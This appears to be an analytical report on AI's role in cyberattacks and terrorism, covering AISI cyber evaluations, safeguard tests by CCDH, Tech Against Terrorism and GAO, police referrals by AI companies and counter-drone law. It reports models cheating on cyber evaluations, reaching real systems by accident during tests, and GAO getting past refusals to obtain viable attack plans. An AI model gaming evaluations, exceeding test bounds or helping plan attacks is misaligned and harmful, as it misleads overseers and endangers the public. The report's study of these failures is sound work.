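### How evaluators measure cyber ability

Tests give a better idea of what the best AI models can do than criminal cases, which show what some attackers did with the models they could get. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has run some of the most detailed tests. In one series, it gives a model many separate hacking problems and estimates how long a human expert would need for each. It then calculates the model's "time horizon", the length of task, measured in expert time, that the model can complete 80 percent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in September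 2025, had a time horizon of 16 minutes.

According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the time horizon of the best models had doubled about every 4.7 months since late 2024. AISI had earlier estimated eight months. The horizon grows almost threefold in a year at the slower rate and about sixfold at the faster one. METR, a non-profit research organisation, found a similar doubling time of 4.2 months for software tasks.

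Two models then beat even the faster trend in spring 2026. AISI's six longest tasks would take an expert eight to 12 hours. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic offered only to selected organisations, solved all six on every attempt. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so for five of them. The test had become too easy to measure either model's limit.

The exact horizon is uncertain because AISI had only six long tasks and had timed few people on them. AISI also capped the amount of text a model could process, which made its estimates too low. The bigger limitation is that a self-contained problem covers only part of a real attack, in which an intruder has to find a way through a whole network, remember what they have learned and recover from mistakes.

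AISI therefore also builds cyber ranges, which are simulated networks. The first, The Last Ones, takes 32 steps to complete, and the model starts with a foothold in a small company's network. In April Mythos Preview became the first model to complete it. A later version of Mythos Preview completed it in six of ten attempts, and GPT-5.5 did so in three of ten. Neither this range nor AISI's second one had anyone defending it.

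The hardest range, Zero Energy, took AISI and the security company SpecterOps five months to build. It had stronger defences and, unlike the earlier ranges, no deliberate way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that two OpenAI models had broken into it without human help. Constantin (2026) gives the details in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*.

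| Model | Completed runs solved | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. Twelve successes in 12 runs imply, with 95 percent confidence, a true success rate of at least 78 percent on this network, but they don't show how the model would do on a different one. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, said the institute had expected the range to last much longer.

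AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result does not show what an ordinary user could get from them. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes that no security team was watching and that a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. According to its own summary, AISI had also found in July that models cheated in all of its cyber evaluations, which is a reason to check how a model reached its goal before trusting its score. Even so, an earlier OpenAI model failed every attempt at Zero Energy, and the difference is hard to explain without a large increase in ability.

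Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed arguments for doubting that the models of early 2026 were as dangerous as their makers suggested, including the point that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber tests. Doubts about the models' raw ability have become much harder to defend since December, though it is still reasonable to question what that ability will mean for real, defended organisations.

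In the summer of 2026, models from Anthropic, Meta, Google and OpenAI reached real systems by accident during security tests, in most cases using basic methods, according to *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026). These incidents are good evidence that the models can enter live, poorly protected systems, but weaker evidence about well-defended ones.

### When others will have the same ability

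Attackers can download open-weight models and run them without a company's supervision. In July 2026 AISI estimated that these models were four to seven months behind the best closed ones on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. If the newer gap held, an open-weight model would match GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November 2026, between March and June 2027.

That is a rough projection from a few models. The gap may widen, especially if the newest closed models made an unusually large improvement. Zero Energy may also be a harder test for open-weight models than the ones AISI used to measure the gap. But a group would not need the best model to attack a poorly defended target. The NCSC had forecast that by 2027 AI tools would very probably enable more state and non-state attackers to break into networks. The events of 2026 are consistent with this forecast for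 criminals and activists.

### From entering a network to damaging a plant

AI agents have reduced the labour and skill needed to break into an ordinary office network. A terrorist group could now try using an agent instead of hiring a criminal hacker, although someone would still have to direct it and recognise its errors.

Causing physical damage also requires knowing the particular plant. Before their 2015 attack on Ukraine's power grid, Russia's Sandworm hackers spent about 14 months learning to operate the equipment. Even if an AI agent had done all their other work instantly, the attack would still have taken that long. An agent might also shorten the learning, but no one has published a good estimate of how much.

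This barrier shows signs of weakening. AISI's second range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system. The later version of Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it, succeeding in three of ten attempts. *Frontier AI helps exploit flaws in tests using key industrial devices* (Jones, 2026) describes an experiment in which Claude helped to develop attacks on controllers that water utilities use. *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reports further research that also suggests the barrier is weakening. However, a simulated plant has no staff who can notice a problem and take over by hand, and a controller tested on its own lacks the rest of the plant's safety equipment.

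NCSC's *Cyber chief* contains an official forecast that Britain will face AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years. This seems likely, and may even be too cautious, since the FBI already reports such attacks worldwide. But critical infrastructure includes banks and telephone companies, and most attacks on it reach only office computers, so the forecast does not imply blackouts or poisoned water.

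Ransomware in hospitals has very probably killed people without damaging any machinery. Such an attack requires access to office computers, which AI agents are already good at getting. The most credible way for agents to add to civilian deaths in the near term is therefore by making attacks on hospitals and their suppliers more frequent. Criminals are the most likely attackers, because they already do this for money. A terrorist group could do it too, but it would have to prefer disrupting care, such as by delaying blood tests and diverting ambulances, to carrying out a bombing, and the NCSC thinks AI is unlikely to change what attackers want (*The impact of AI on cyber threat*, 2026).

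### Defenders with the same models

A model that can find a flaw for an attacker can also find it for the company that wrote the software. According to RUSI, a London defence institute, Mythos Preview reportedly helped identify 271 flaws in Firefox alone, though their severity was not public. Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, said in November 2026 that big technology companies were fixing hundreds of flaws in a single update. Volunteers and companies that maintain Linux, the operating system behind much of the internet, had fixed more than a thousand in a month. Expert Insights' *Frontier AI Models Are An Opportunity For Security Teams* reports that Google disrupted the first known campaign to use AI to exploit a previously unknown flaw.

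These numbers are encouraging, but they measure repairs, not attacks prevented. Attackers might never have targeted some of the flaws. Officials had seen no overall rise in exploitation by early November, which may be partly due to the repairs or to a delay in attackers' adoption of AI.

Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, expects AI agents to help attackers more than defenders in the short term. Attackers can let an agent act freely and accept its mistakes, but a hospital can't let one shut down computers whenever it detects a possible intruder. The British government is developing a "Cyber Shield" that would use AI agents to identify and respond to attacks across the country, according to Futurescot. Chismon thinks such autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

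The NCSC says that ordinary good practice could prevent nearly all the AI-assisted attacks it has seen. This is more reassuring for a bank with a large security team than for a small water utility, where a flaw that the software company fixes in a day stays open until somebody installs the update. Intruders with little skill were already getting into such utilities in 2023 and 2024.

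## Tests of AI models' safeguards against terrorist requests, 2025 to 2026

AI companies train their models to refuse requests for help with violence, and they monitor accounts and close some of them. In 2025 and 2026 four organisations, two of them working together, tested these safeguards by sending AI models the sort of requests an attacker might send. In each test, the models gave at least some answers that the testers thought would help an attacker. None of the tests showed whether those answers would make someone more likely to carry out an attack.

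### Ten chatbots and a 13-year-old boy

In late 2025, researchers from the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a non-profit watchdog, and the broadcaster CNN posed as 13-year-old boys in the United States and Ireland. They asked ten chatbots for help with attacks ranging from school shootings to bombings. AFP's *Study says AI chatbots help plot attacks* reports that eight of the ten helped in more than half of their responses, with advice on places to attack and weapons to use. The other two, Anthropic's Claude and Snapchat's My AI, refused more than half the time. AFP's account mentions no drones or cyberattacks.

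A request from a child who talks about shooting people should be among the easiest to refuse, so the results are a serious finding about how well chatbots protect children. They are weaker evidence of what a terrorist would gain, because advice on where to attack counts as assistance even if the same information is on a map.

Some of the worst responses offered encouragement rather than information. Character.AI, a service for talking to invented characters, suggested that the user physically assault a politician he disliked. DeepSeek, a Chinese model, ended its advice on weapons with "Happy (and safe) shooting!" These remarks would not make anyone more skilled, but they might strengthen the resolve of someone still undecided. A study that measured only technical help would miss this effect.

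Meta told AFP that it had taken immediate steps to fix the problem in its chatbot. Google objected that the researchers had tested an older model, and said its current one gave no "actionable" information beyond what a library or the open web provides. Companies can make the first objection to almost any published test, because they replace their models every few months. Google supported its second point, a claim about uplift, only with an internal review.

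### Twenty-seven models and a third of the answers

A much larger test followed in July 2026. Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* (2026) gives the results of testing 27 models on a benchmark, a standard set of questions for comparing models, which the organisation based on real terrorist uses of AI. It puts the number of prompts at "almost 2,500", while DW's *Could AI help al-Qaeda and other groups plan terror attacks?* (2026) gives "more than 2,300".

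The models fully refused 57 percent of the time. According to DW, 32 percent of all responses contained what Tech Against Terrorism considered usable help beyond what a web search easily finds. That is about three quarters of the responses that weren't full refusals. In 15 percent of responses, the model began by refusing and then supplied the content anyway, so a count based only on the opening words would have put the refusal rate at 72 percent.

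The 32 percent figure is the share of responses that gave usable help, but DW's introduction reports it as a third of chatbots being willing to help. The models varied widely, and two were open-weight models with their safeguards removed. If every model received the same number of prompts, those two could account for at most about seven of the 32 percentage points, and the other 25 would still have given usable help in at least 27 percent of their responses.

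Claude and the open-weight model Falcon3 ranked safest, and Tech Against Terrorism found that whether a model was open or closed did not explain the ranking. Small differences in rank may mean little. If the total of almost 2,500 covers all 27 models, each answered only about 90 prompts, and chance alone could move a model's score by about ten percentage points either way. A model can also score well because it has too little knowledge to give a usable answer.

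The models refused about 80 percent of requests about explosives but only around a third of those about some other weapons, which suggests that developers have concentrated on the most familiar dangers. The weapon categories in the published summary did not include drones or cyberattacks.

Tech Against Terrorism calls its results a conservative minimum because it asked single questions, only in English, and covered 26 of the 151 terrorist uses it had identified. A persistent user would probably get more help from the models. But nobody yet knows whether the models would do better or worse on the other 125 uses. The organisation also hopes to help developers with their safety testing, so it has some interest in showing that they need a test devoted to terrorism.

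### Four plans for Congress's auditors

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which carries out investigations for the US Congress, asked AI models for complete attack plans. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on 18 November, covers ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok, the four most used generative AI platforms as of April 2026. Senator Maggie Hassan requested the work.

After talking to experts, GAO chose two scenarios: a homemade bomb meant to cause mass casualties, and an attack on the electrical grid meant to cause economic harm. It randomly assigned two AI platforms to each. Both bombing plans involved a bomb in a vehicle. One of the grid plans involved a drone attack on substations, and the other involved firearms. Nothing in the published findings suggests that the drone would have chosen its own target. GAO did not test a cyberattack.

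Each platform produced its plan in less than 12 hours. Every platform refused requests, removed information or suspended an account at some point, but GAO got around these safeguards in all four tests.

GAO did not publish which model versions it used. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), it withheld the model information to prevent misuse and did not disclose which platform produced which plan. The tests took place in spring 2026, so they can't have included models released later, such as GPT-6.2 Astra.

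ABC News also reports that GAO ran the experiment only once with each platform. This is enough to show that the safeguards could fail, but not how often. If each attempt had a 50 percent chance of success, all four would still succeed about one time in 16. A lower success rate would be only partly reassuring, because an attacker can try again unless the company notices and closes the account.

### What GAO meant by "viable"

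GAO judged the plans itself, using research, surveillance and interviews with experts, including a bomb squad commander at a big-city fire department. It assessed whether the information was "sufficient to plan and execute an attack". It also asked the experts which parts of the plans it could check safely, since it was not going to test the instructions by building and detonating a bomb.

A "viable plan" is therefore one that investigators and experts think could work, even if it contains errors. When the investigators visited sites, they found that one plan had put roads in the wrong place and that high walls would make the targets in another hard to see (Mascaro, 2026, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*). Such mistakes might stop some attackers but only delay others.

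A workable plan is only part of an attack. Skyler Philippi had a plan and a drone for attacking a Nashville substation in 2024, but the FBI supplied the supposed explosive. The people who damaged substations in California in 2013 and North Carolina in 2022 had no known help from a chatbot. An AI platform could therefore produce a viable plan for attacking the grid and still add very little to what the attacker could already do.

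### The companies' replies

In the replies that Mascaro quotes, none of the four companies rejected GAO's general finding. Anthropic accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content out of an AI system, and said it took the finding seriously but could not verify GAO's results. Google said GAO had tested earlier models. OpenAI acknowledged that work remained, and SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, said it was working to improve safety with each release. All four told GAO they had strengthened their models and safeguards since the spring.

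Those improvements may be real, but GAO's test can't confirm them. That would require repeating the test on the newer models, several times for each one, and letting an outside expert read the full conversations. GAO shared its findings with the companies on request, but that doesn't mean the companies can reproduce them.

GAO's report has no recommendations section. In its concluding observations, GAO said that AI in its current state can be dangerous and that its misuse is a growing risk. The tests support the first claim, but one round of testing can't show a trend, so the claim that the risk is growing needs other evidence. Hassan went further and said a major AI-assisted attack was a matter of "when — not if" unless Congress acted. No chatbot test could support that prediction, because it is about people's intentions.

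In March 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee asked GAO how AI has changed what extremists are able to do. GAO's report also does not settle that question, since the covert project behind it had begun three months earlier and studied only the chatbots' answers.

### Novices, web searches and suspended accounts

Professional investigators made GAO's requests, and they had experts to tell them which answers were sound. GAO cautions that the time needed to get results could vary with the user's experience. A beginner might not notice a wrong answer, or might understand a correct one and still be unable to carry it out. Members of Boko Haram died while following a chatbot's instructions for explosives, even though they had colleagues and foreign trainers to help them. Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that people in Yemen had tried and failed to build missiles with its model, according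 to ABC News.

It is harder to tell whether a web search would have worked as well. GAO acknowledges that the information wasn't new, but says the platforms turned it into viable plans within hours rather than weeks or months. If GAO is right, that could matter a great deal, because someone who would lose interest after two weeks of reading might persist for one evening, and shorter preparation gives relatives and police less time to notice. But GAO's summary of its method includes no second team that planned the same attacks using only the web, so the time saved is an estimate.

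Tech Against Terrorism tried to count only help that went beyond what a web search would provide. Its figure is therefore more informative than a plain compliance rate, but it is still a judgement about text. Rueben Dass, who studies lone-actor terrorism, told DW that would-be attackers can find bomb-making information fairly easily without AI. He expects more attacks to involve AI but doubts that it will make them more successful. Adam Hadley, who runs Tech Against Terrorism, conceded that a determined person will eventually find most information. He is more worried about AI's ability to hold a conversation, and contrasted a bomb-making manual with a "bomb-making coach".

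That worry is plausible, and it fits what former Boko Haram members said about getting specific answers to specific problems. But Hadley's benchmark can't test it, because the benchmark consisted of single questions, and a coach has to respond to what went wrong the last time.

The tests show even less about whether a company would have caught a real attacker. GAO's summary table puts refusals, removed information and suspended accounts in one row, so it doesn't show how many accounts the companies suspended, or when. Suspending an account after the attacker has copied the plan doesn't undo the help, though the company could still prevent the attack by telling the police who the user was.

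Companies don't always tell the police about users they ban. AFP reports that eight months before an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, Canada, OpenAI banned an account linked to the killer but did not tell the police because it saw no sign of an imminent attack. A fuller test of safeguards would record whether anyone at the company reviewed the account, how long that took and whether the conversation would have met the company's threshold for calling the police.

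### How to measure uplift

A controlled experiment could measure the uplift that these tests left out. Researchers would recruit volunteers about as skilled as the attackers they worry about, randomly assign them to three groups, and give everyone the same harmless task, such as repairing an unfamiliar machine or breaking into a practice network. One group would have only the web, the second would also have a chatbot with its normal safeguards, and the third would have the web and the same chatbot with its safeguards switched off. Judges would score the work without knowing which group each volunteer was in.

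If 25 percent of the web group and 30 percent of a chatbot group finished the task, the uplift would be five percentage points, even if the chatbot had answered every question. The gap between the two chatbot groups would show how much the safeguards lowered the completion rate. None of the three published tests measured that gap.

Such a study would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a rise in the success rate from 10 to 20 percent, at the usual level of statistical significance. Tricia Bacon's estimate that AI has made some groups 5 or 10 percent better at some activities might correspond to a rise from 50 to 55 percent, and detecting that would take nearly 1,600 people per group. A study with 30 people in each group could easily find no significant difference even if AI gave every attacker a modest advantage.

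Even a large study of physical attacks would mainly cover the technical part of preparing one. A study of cyberattacks could be more realistic, because breaking into a practice network is much closer to the real activity. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) already has such networks, but its published results mostly show what a model can do by itself rather than how much it helps a beginner.

### Open-weight models without safeguards

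The two open-weight models without safeguards in Tech Against Terrorism's benchmark complied with 89 and 100 percent of requests. This leaves little doubt that removing safeguards can eliminate nearly all of a model's resistance to such requests, though two models are a small sample. The compliance rates don't measure accuracy, since a weak model may give instructions that don't work.

Open models limit any policy that relies on developers. OpenAI can update ChatGPT, suspend an account or pass a conversation to the police, but a developer can do none of this for a copy that somebody runs on their own computer, and it can't recall copies already in circulation. It can still test a model before release, leave some dangerous knowledge out of the training, or decide not to release the model. Tech Against Terrorism wants governments to track the versions without safeguards, and it favours controls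 on how models are distributed and evaluated, but it does not want a ban on open models.

Better safeguards on commercial chatbots would still be worthwhile, because most known attackers have used these chatbots. Boko Haram's units even paid for subscriptions. Some users would probably switch to open-weight models if the commercial ones became stricter. Those models would be less capable at first, but perhaps not for long. If they lag in planning physical attacks by about as much as AISI found on cyber tasks, an open-weight model could match the chatbots that GAO tested in spring 2026 before the end of that year.

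## Detection, counter-drone law and controls on AI models, 2018 to 2026

A chatbot's refusal is one of several things that can stop an attack. A relative may call the police, officers may bring down a drone, and an AI company may report a user or withhold its strongest model from the public. Tips and informants have the best record so far. Most of the new laws concern drones, and in practice they protect a few large events.

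### How plots come to light

Lone attackers often tell other people what they intend to do. Gill, Horgan and Deckert (2014), in *Bombing Alone*, studied 119 lone-actor terrorists and found that 64 percent had told family or friends that they intended to engage in terrorism. In 82 percent of cases, other people knew about the grievance behind the plan. The sample includes people who carried out attacks, so it is less biased towards careless plotters than a list of arrests would be. Some of those attacks went ahead although somebody knew, which shows the limits of relying on tips.

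Recent drone plots fit this pattern. A mother's call exposed the alleged White House plot, and Skyler Philippi talked to informants in Nashville. Suspicious purchases can also reveal a plot, but only if the police follow up. They reportedly failed to do so when a seller warned them about Aum Shinrikyo's helicopters.

Relatives and shopkeepers are less likely to notice someone preparing a cyberattack, because nearly all the work happens at a desk. Their tips, which have stopped many physical plots, may therefore help less against cyberattacks.

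### Chat records as evidence

A plotter who asks a chatbot for help has fewer accomplices who might inform on them, but a court can order the company that runs the chatbot to hand over the conversation. Winston & Strawn's *Damien Diggs Discusses Use of Generative AI Chats as Digital Evidence* (2025) describes the first known federal search warrant for OpenAI user data, which a court in Maine issued in a case unrelated to terrorism.

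Chatbot conversations are still uncommon as evidence in public court records. TechSpot reports that The Washington Post found them cited in 12 public court cases over two years, though the true number is probably higher because much evidence never becomes public. These conversations generally lack the legal protection given to confidential talks with a lawyer or doctor.

The allegation of chatbot use in the Delhi bombing case appears in the charge sheet, according to Small Wars Journal (2026), so prosecutors will have to support it in court. Court documents also include the ChatGPT transcripts of Phoenix Ikner, the suspect in a fatal shooting at Florida State University in 2025. He asked how the country would react to a shooting at the university, according to WKMG ClickOrlando's *FSU shooting suspect used ChatGPT to help plan fatal attack* (2026).

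Incriminating chatbot records don't guarantee a conviction, since angry messages may show a person's state of mind without showing what they did. Prosecutors accused Jonathan Rinderknecht of starting the Palisades fire in Los Angeles and used his ChatGPT records against him, including a question about why he was always angry. The jury split ten to two in his favour and the judge declared a mistrial, according to AInauten's *ChatGPT-Logs landen als Beweismittel im Prozess um das Palisades-Feuer*.

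The Delhi and Florida records came to light after people had died, so they show that AI use leaves a trail, but not that the trail prevents attacks. There is no good public evidence on how often AI has helped plotters avoid the police. Former Boko Haram members mentioned using it for operational security, but plotters who stayed hidden would not appear in court records. Commercial chatbots probably expose more amateur plotters than they help to hide. The police have less of an advantage if the attacker uses an open-weight model, because no company sees the conversation.

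### When a company calls the police

In June 2025, OpenAI's automated system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who went on to commit the Tumbler Ridge killings in February 2026. Staff reviewed the account. About a dozen employees discussed the messages, and some urged managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The company banned the account but decided that it did not meet the threshold for telling the police.

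Monitoring had found the account, so the failure, if there was one, was in the decision that followed. O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, wrote to a Canadian minister that the company had since made its criteria for police referral more flexible, because a user may be dangerous without discussing a target, method and date. Under the new criteria, OpenAI would have referred the account to the police. A ban is also a weak measure if the user can return. O'Leary disclosed that the killer had used a second ChatGPT account, which the company discovered only after the police released the killer's name.

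Nobody can know whether a referral would have prevented the killings. Eight months before the attack, the police would have had to identify the user, take the report seriously and find legal grounds to act. Families of the victims have sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, alleging complicity, according to ABC17 News.

In two cases from August 2026, alerts from OpenAI reportedly led to arrests. In Florida, a man allegedly gave ChatGPT a detailed plan to murder his former girlfriend, and OpenAI reported him to the FBI. OECD's *ChatGPT Detects and Reports Murder Plan, Leading to Arrest in Florida* (2026) judges that the report plausibly prevented harm. But he had repeatedly called and texted the woman and sent her photographs of guns, according to Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*, so she had reason to call the police herself. In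 Brazil, the man arrested had discussed harming his eight-year-old son, according to OECD's *ChatGPT Alerts Authorities to Suspected Child Harm Plot in Brazil* (2026).

Neither case involved terrorism, a drone or a cyberattack, but they show that a company can pass on a warning early enough for an arrest. They don't show how many reports uncover no threat. OpenAI had about 800 million weekly users in late 2025. If its system wrongly flagged one in 100,000 of them each week, its staff would have 8,000 false alarms to review. A lower threshold for calling the police would catch more people like Van Rootselaar, but it would also send officers to the homes of novelists, teenagers and people in distress who pose no threat.

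Companies also publish reports on misuse, which help other companies and governments recognise the same attackers. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026) describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister and to edit reports on other covert operations. ChatGPT refused the planning request, but the user's messages revealed much about the wider effort.

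### From Gatwick to the Safer Skies Act

Counter-drone law has mostly followed public scares. Three months after drone sightings closed Gatwick in December 2018, the British government widened the no-fly zone around airports to about five kilometres. The Air Traffic Management and Unmanned Aircraft Act 2021 then gave police the power to make a pilot land a drone and to stop and search people suspected of certain drone offences. Those powers are useful once officers have found the pilot, which they never did at Gatwick.

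In the United States, most police could not legally interfere with a drone in the air. Federal agencies got the authority to use the most effective counter-drone technology only in late 2018, according to HSToday, and state and local police still risked breaking federal laws against wiretapping and destroying aircraft. More than 30 governors asked Congress for a change in September 2025, and President Trump signed the Safer Skies Act on 18 December as part of the annual defence law.

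The act exempts trained state and local officers from those laws in certain circumstances, as Fox Rothschild's *Counter Drone Technology Coming to Your Town* (2026) explains. It also extends federal agencies' powers through 2028, according to Route Fifty's *Defense law includes expanded counter-drone authority* (2026). But state and local officers need federal training and rules. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CTIA Seeks Reconsideration of Four C-UAS Actions* (2026) dates the interim rule to 1 July 2026, nearly three weeks after the World Cup began. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, has since challenged related decisions by the communications regulator, arguing that one departs from the regulator's interpretation of jamming.

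Training may limit local counter-drone policing for longer than the law does. *American police leaders discuss the threat of malicious drones* (2026), the Police Executive Research Forum's account of a meeting, describes a two-week FBI course in Alabama with at most 16 students per class. Classes run one after another all year would train at most 416 officers, and the United States has roughly 18,000 law enforcement agencies. Most small agencies don't need their own team, and the FBI may add classes, but for several years most local police will have to ask others for help.

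In October 2025, days after drone sightings shut Munich airport, Germany's cabinet also approved a bill to let the federal police disable or shoot down drones. The federal police launched a counter-drone unit that December. The European Commission's action plan, published in February 2026, supports standardised testing of counter-drone systems. An INTERPOL specialist quoted in the organisation's *Defending against drones in the air and at sea* considers such testing essential because development has so far been "ad hoc".

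In their brief for Australia's Lowy Institute, Paterson and Khalil recommend national counter-drone task forces that share what they learn, and rules on drone design that make malicious flights easier to identify. They also want governments to pay attention to 3D printing, presumably because design rules would do little about drones built at home.

### DJI gives up its no-fly zones

Geofencing, software that stops a drone from entering restricted areas, has become a weaker safeguard. The Chinese company DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, had used it since 2013. In January 2025 DJI replaced most of these blocks in the United States with warnings, after making a similar change in Britain and parts of the European Union in 2024.

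DJI said the change returned responsibility to the pilot, where regulators place it. It added that the authorities now had Remote ID, a signal that most registered drones must broadcast to identify themselves. Brendan Schulman, DJI's former head of policy, warned that the effect could be large among pilots who know little about the restrictions.

Both points are reasonable, but they mostly concern innocent pilots. Geofencing was never a strong barrier to a determined attacker, and Don Rassler doubted that it had stopped Islamic State. It may have been more useful indirectly, because if fewer hobbyists stray over a stadium, police have fewer harmless drones to check and a better chance of spotting a hostile one.

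### The World Cup and everyone else

All 78 World Cup matches in the United States had counter-drone equipment, according to ABC News' *All 78 World Cup matches have counter-drone technology* (2026). Inside Unmanned Systems' *NYPD Stands Up Permanent Counter-Drone Unit Under Safer Skies Act* reports that the FBI fielded about 60 specially trained state and local officers across the 11 host cities, and that the federal government had given the host areas half of a $500 million counter-drone fund.

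Putman (2026), in *FBI agents seized more than 700 illegal drones during World Cup*, also reports that more than 1,600 drones were detected. The other counts that officials often cite measure different things.

| Place and period | Number | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| World Cup venues, summer 2026 | More than 1,600 | Drones that authorities detected trying to enter no-drone zones |
| World Cup venues, summer 2026 | More than 700 | Drones seized |
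| Los Angeles World Cup sites, 39 days | 59 | Drones seized |
| National Football League stadiums, 2025 season | About 2,800 | Flights into restricted airspace |
| New York City, June and July 2025 | About 23,000 a month | Illicit flights of any kind |

ABC7 Los Angeles' *More than 300 drones have been seized since start of World Cup* (2026) explains that the total includes drones that officers took from people on the ground, so a seizure doesn't always mean that equipment brought down a drone. Some pilots may have turned back, so the figures don't imply that 900 drones got through. The tournament is good evidence that well-funded teams can find large numbers of careless pilots, but much weaker evidence that they could stop an attacker, because no publicly known attacker tested them.

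Most gatherings have no comparable protection. In September 2025 an FBI official told Congress that the bureau could provide counter-drone protection for 0.05 percent of more than 240,000 gatherings, or about 120, according to C-UAS Hub's *Governors warn drone threats pose growing homeland security gap*. The World Cup matches would account for nearly two thirds of those. The new law should raise the number, but the equipment is expensive, trained staff are scarce, and crowds also gather at school games, markets and places of worship.

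The Congressional Research Service's *Law Enforcement and the Evolving Counter-Unmanned Aircraft Systems (C-UAS) Landscape* (2026) quotes a warning that criminals can use drones for reconnaissance because the aircraft fly past ground barriers such as bollards and checkpoints.

### Bringing a drone down above a crowd

Finding a drone is usually safer than stopping it. *Drones Are Law Enforcement’s Friend & Foe* notes that a disabled drone may fall on the people below. If it carries a weapon, the fall may cause the harm the attacker intended. Jamming can interfere with other radio equipment. According to Defense Daily, the police forum's earlier report on malicious drones found that countermeasures existed but that nobody had thoroughly tested them in American cities.

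Officers therefore have to decide quickly with poor information. Nearly every drone they see is harmless, and intervening against a harmless one could injure someone. But if the drone is carrying a bomb, waiting could be far worse. The National Football League reduces the problem by pointing a stadium camera at each drone it detects and sending police to find the pilot. This works well when the pilot is a hobbyist in a car park. It would help less against a drone that follows a pre-set route or uses AI-assisted guidance, because reaching the pilot may not stop the flight.

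### "A Clear and Present Danger"

The Police Executive Research Forum, a Washington organisation that advises police chiefs, published *A Clear and Present Danger* in September 2026. It drew on questionnaires from 269 law enforcement agencies and a May meeting of about 150 police executives, officials and industry representatives. SmarterArticles' *AI Drones and Police Warnings* (2026) summarises the evidence, including the World Cup, football and New York figures. The forum's director, Chuck Wexler, compared complacency about drones with the failure of imagination before September 11. He had visited Ukraine several times, and in May thought an attack in the United States was only a matter of time.

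The report's evidence is less alarming than its title. It acknowledges that the country has not had even the small drone attacks that have injured people elsewhere, and it found no reports that any of the drones seized at the World Cup were armed. Micheal Torphy of the FBI told the meeting that about 99.5 percent of the people his colleagues encounter are "careless and clueless". If that applied to New York's 23,000 monthly flights, about 115 would involve someone outside that group, and most of these people would presumably be smugglers, snoops or hobbyists who don't care about the rules.

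The New York figure is also a poor measure of danger, because the city bans nearly all take-offs and landings without a permit. Even a flight from a roof to film a sunset counts as illicit. The football figure, which averages about ten flights a game, is more useful because it covers restricted airspace above crowds.

The risk may not be negligible even though all 700 drones were unarmed, because a single armed drone could kill people. If the 700 were a random sample, we could say with 95 percent confidence only that fewer than about one in 230 such drones carried a weapon. The Nashville plot and the alleged Phoenix plot are better evidence that some Americans want to carry out drone attacks than any count of stray drones.

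Little of the report is about AI. Wexler is concerned that AI-guided drones in Ukraine emit little or no signal for counter-drone systems to intercept. This is a sound reason not to rely on jamming alone, but it isn't evidence that American extremists have such drones. Motorola Solutions, which sells equipment to police forces, supports the series in which the report appeared. That is a reason to be careful with advice to buy more technology, though it doesn't make the figures wrong.

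Critics of such warnings can point to false alarms, but these do not show that defences are adequate. Thousands of people reported mysterious drones over New Jersey in late 2024, and two administrations concluded that the flights were lawful, according to Daskal's Senate testimony (2025). In March 2026 the FBI warned that Iran might send drones from ships to attack California. Stodder (2026), in *The Drone Threat to America's Cities*, notes that the intelligence was unverified and there was no evidence of a plot. Daskal still thought existing powers inadequate, and Stodder considers the defences of American cities "nearly nonexistent".

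Another objection is that fear of drones helps police acquire more drones of their own. *Hundreds of Drone-as-First-Responder Programs Could Soon Be Launched Across the Country* (Lipton, 2026), written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, describes drones that police send ahead of officers to emergency calls. US regulators approved 976 such programmes between 2018 and April 2025, and more than that in the next ten months. The New York police flew drones 2,595 times in the first quarter of 2026. A watchdog cited by StateScoop had already called the department's programme a "sprawling surveillance operation". In *Lawmakers Must Act Now to Prevent Armed Police Drones*, Guariglia (2026) argues that legislators should act before police start arming their drones.

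This objection is strong against routine police flights over neighbourhoods and weaker against a drone detector at a stadium. The detector still raises some of the same concern, because an exemption from wiretapping law lets police intercept signals between a drone and its pilot, and almost none of those pilots are criminals in any serious sense. Rules on how long police keep the data would address part of the concern without leaving the stadium undefended.

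### Who gets the strongest models

For cyberattacks, the closest equivalent to a no-fly zone is restricting access to an AI model, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview. A company can check a few hundred organisations much more thoroughly than millions of anonymous users, and the restriction gives defenders some time to prepare.

Defenders may not get much time. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on cyber tests that same spring, and open-weight models were only months behind. A restriction by one company therefore delays attackers only until another developer releases a similar model with fewer controls. Even a few months help if software companies fix flaws and hospitals install the patches in that time.

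Restricted access also depends on keeping approved accounts secure and spotting misuse by the people who have them. Anthropic's reports show that monitoring can catch spies and extortionists, though sometimes only after they have broken into many organisations.

### Bills on AI-enabled terrorism

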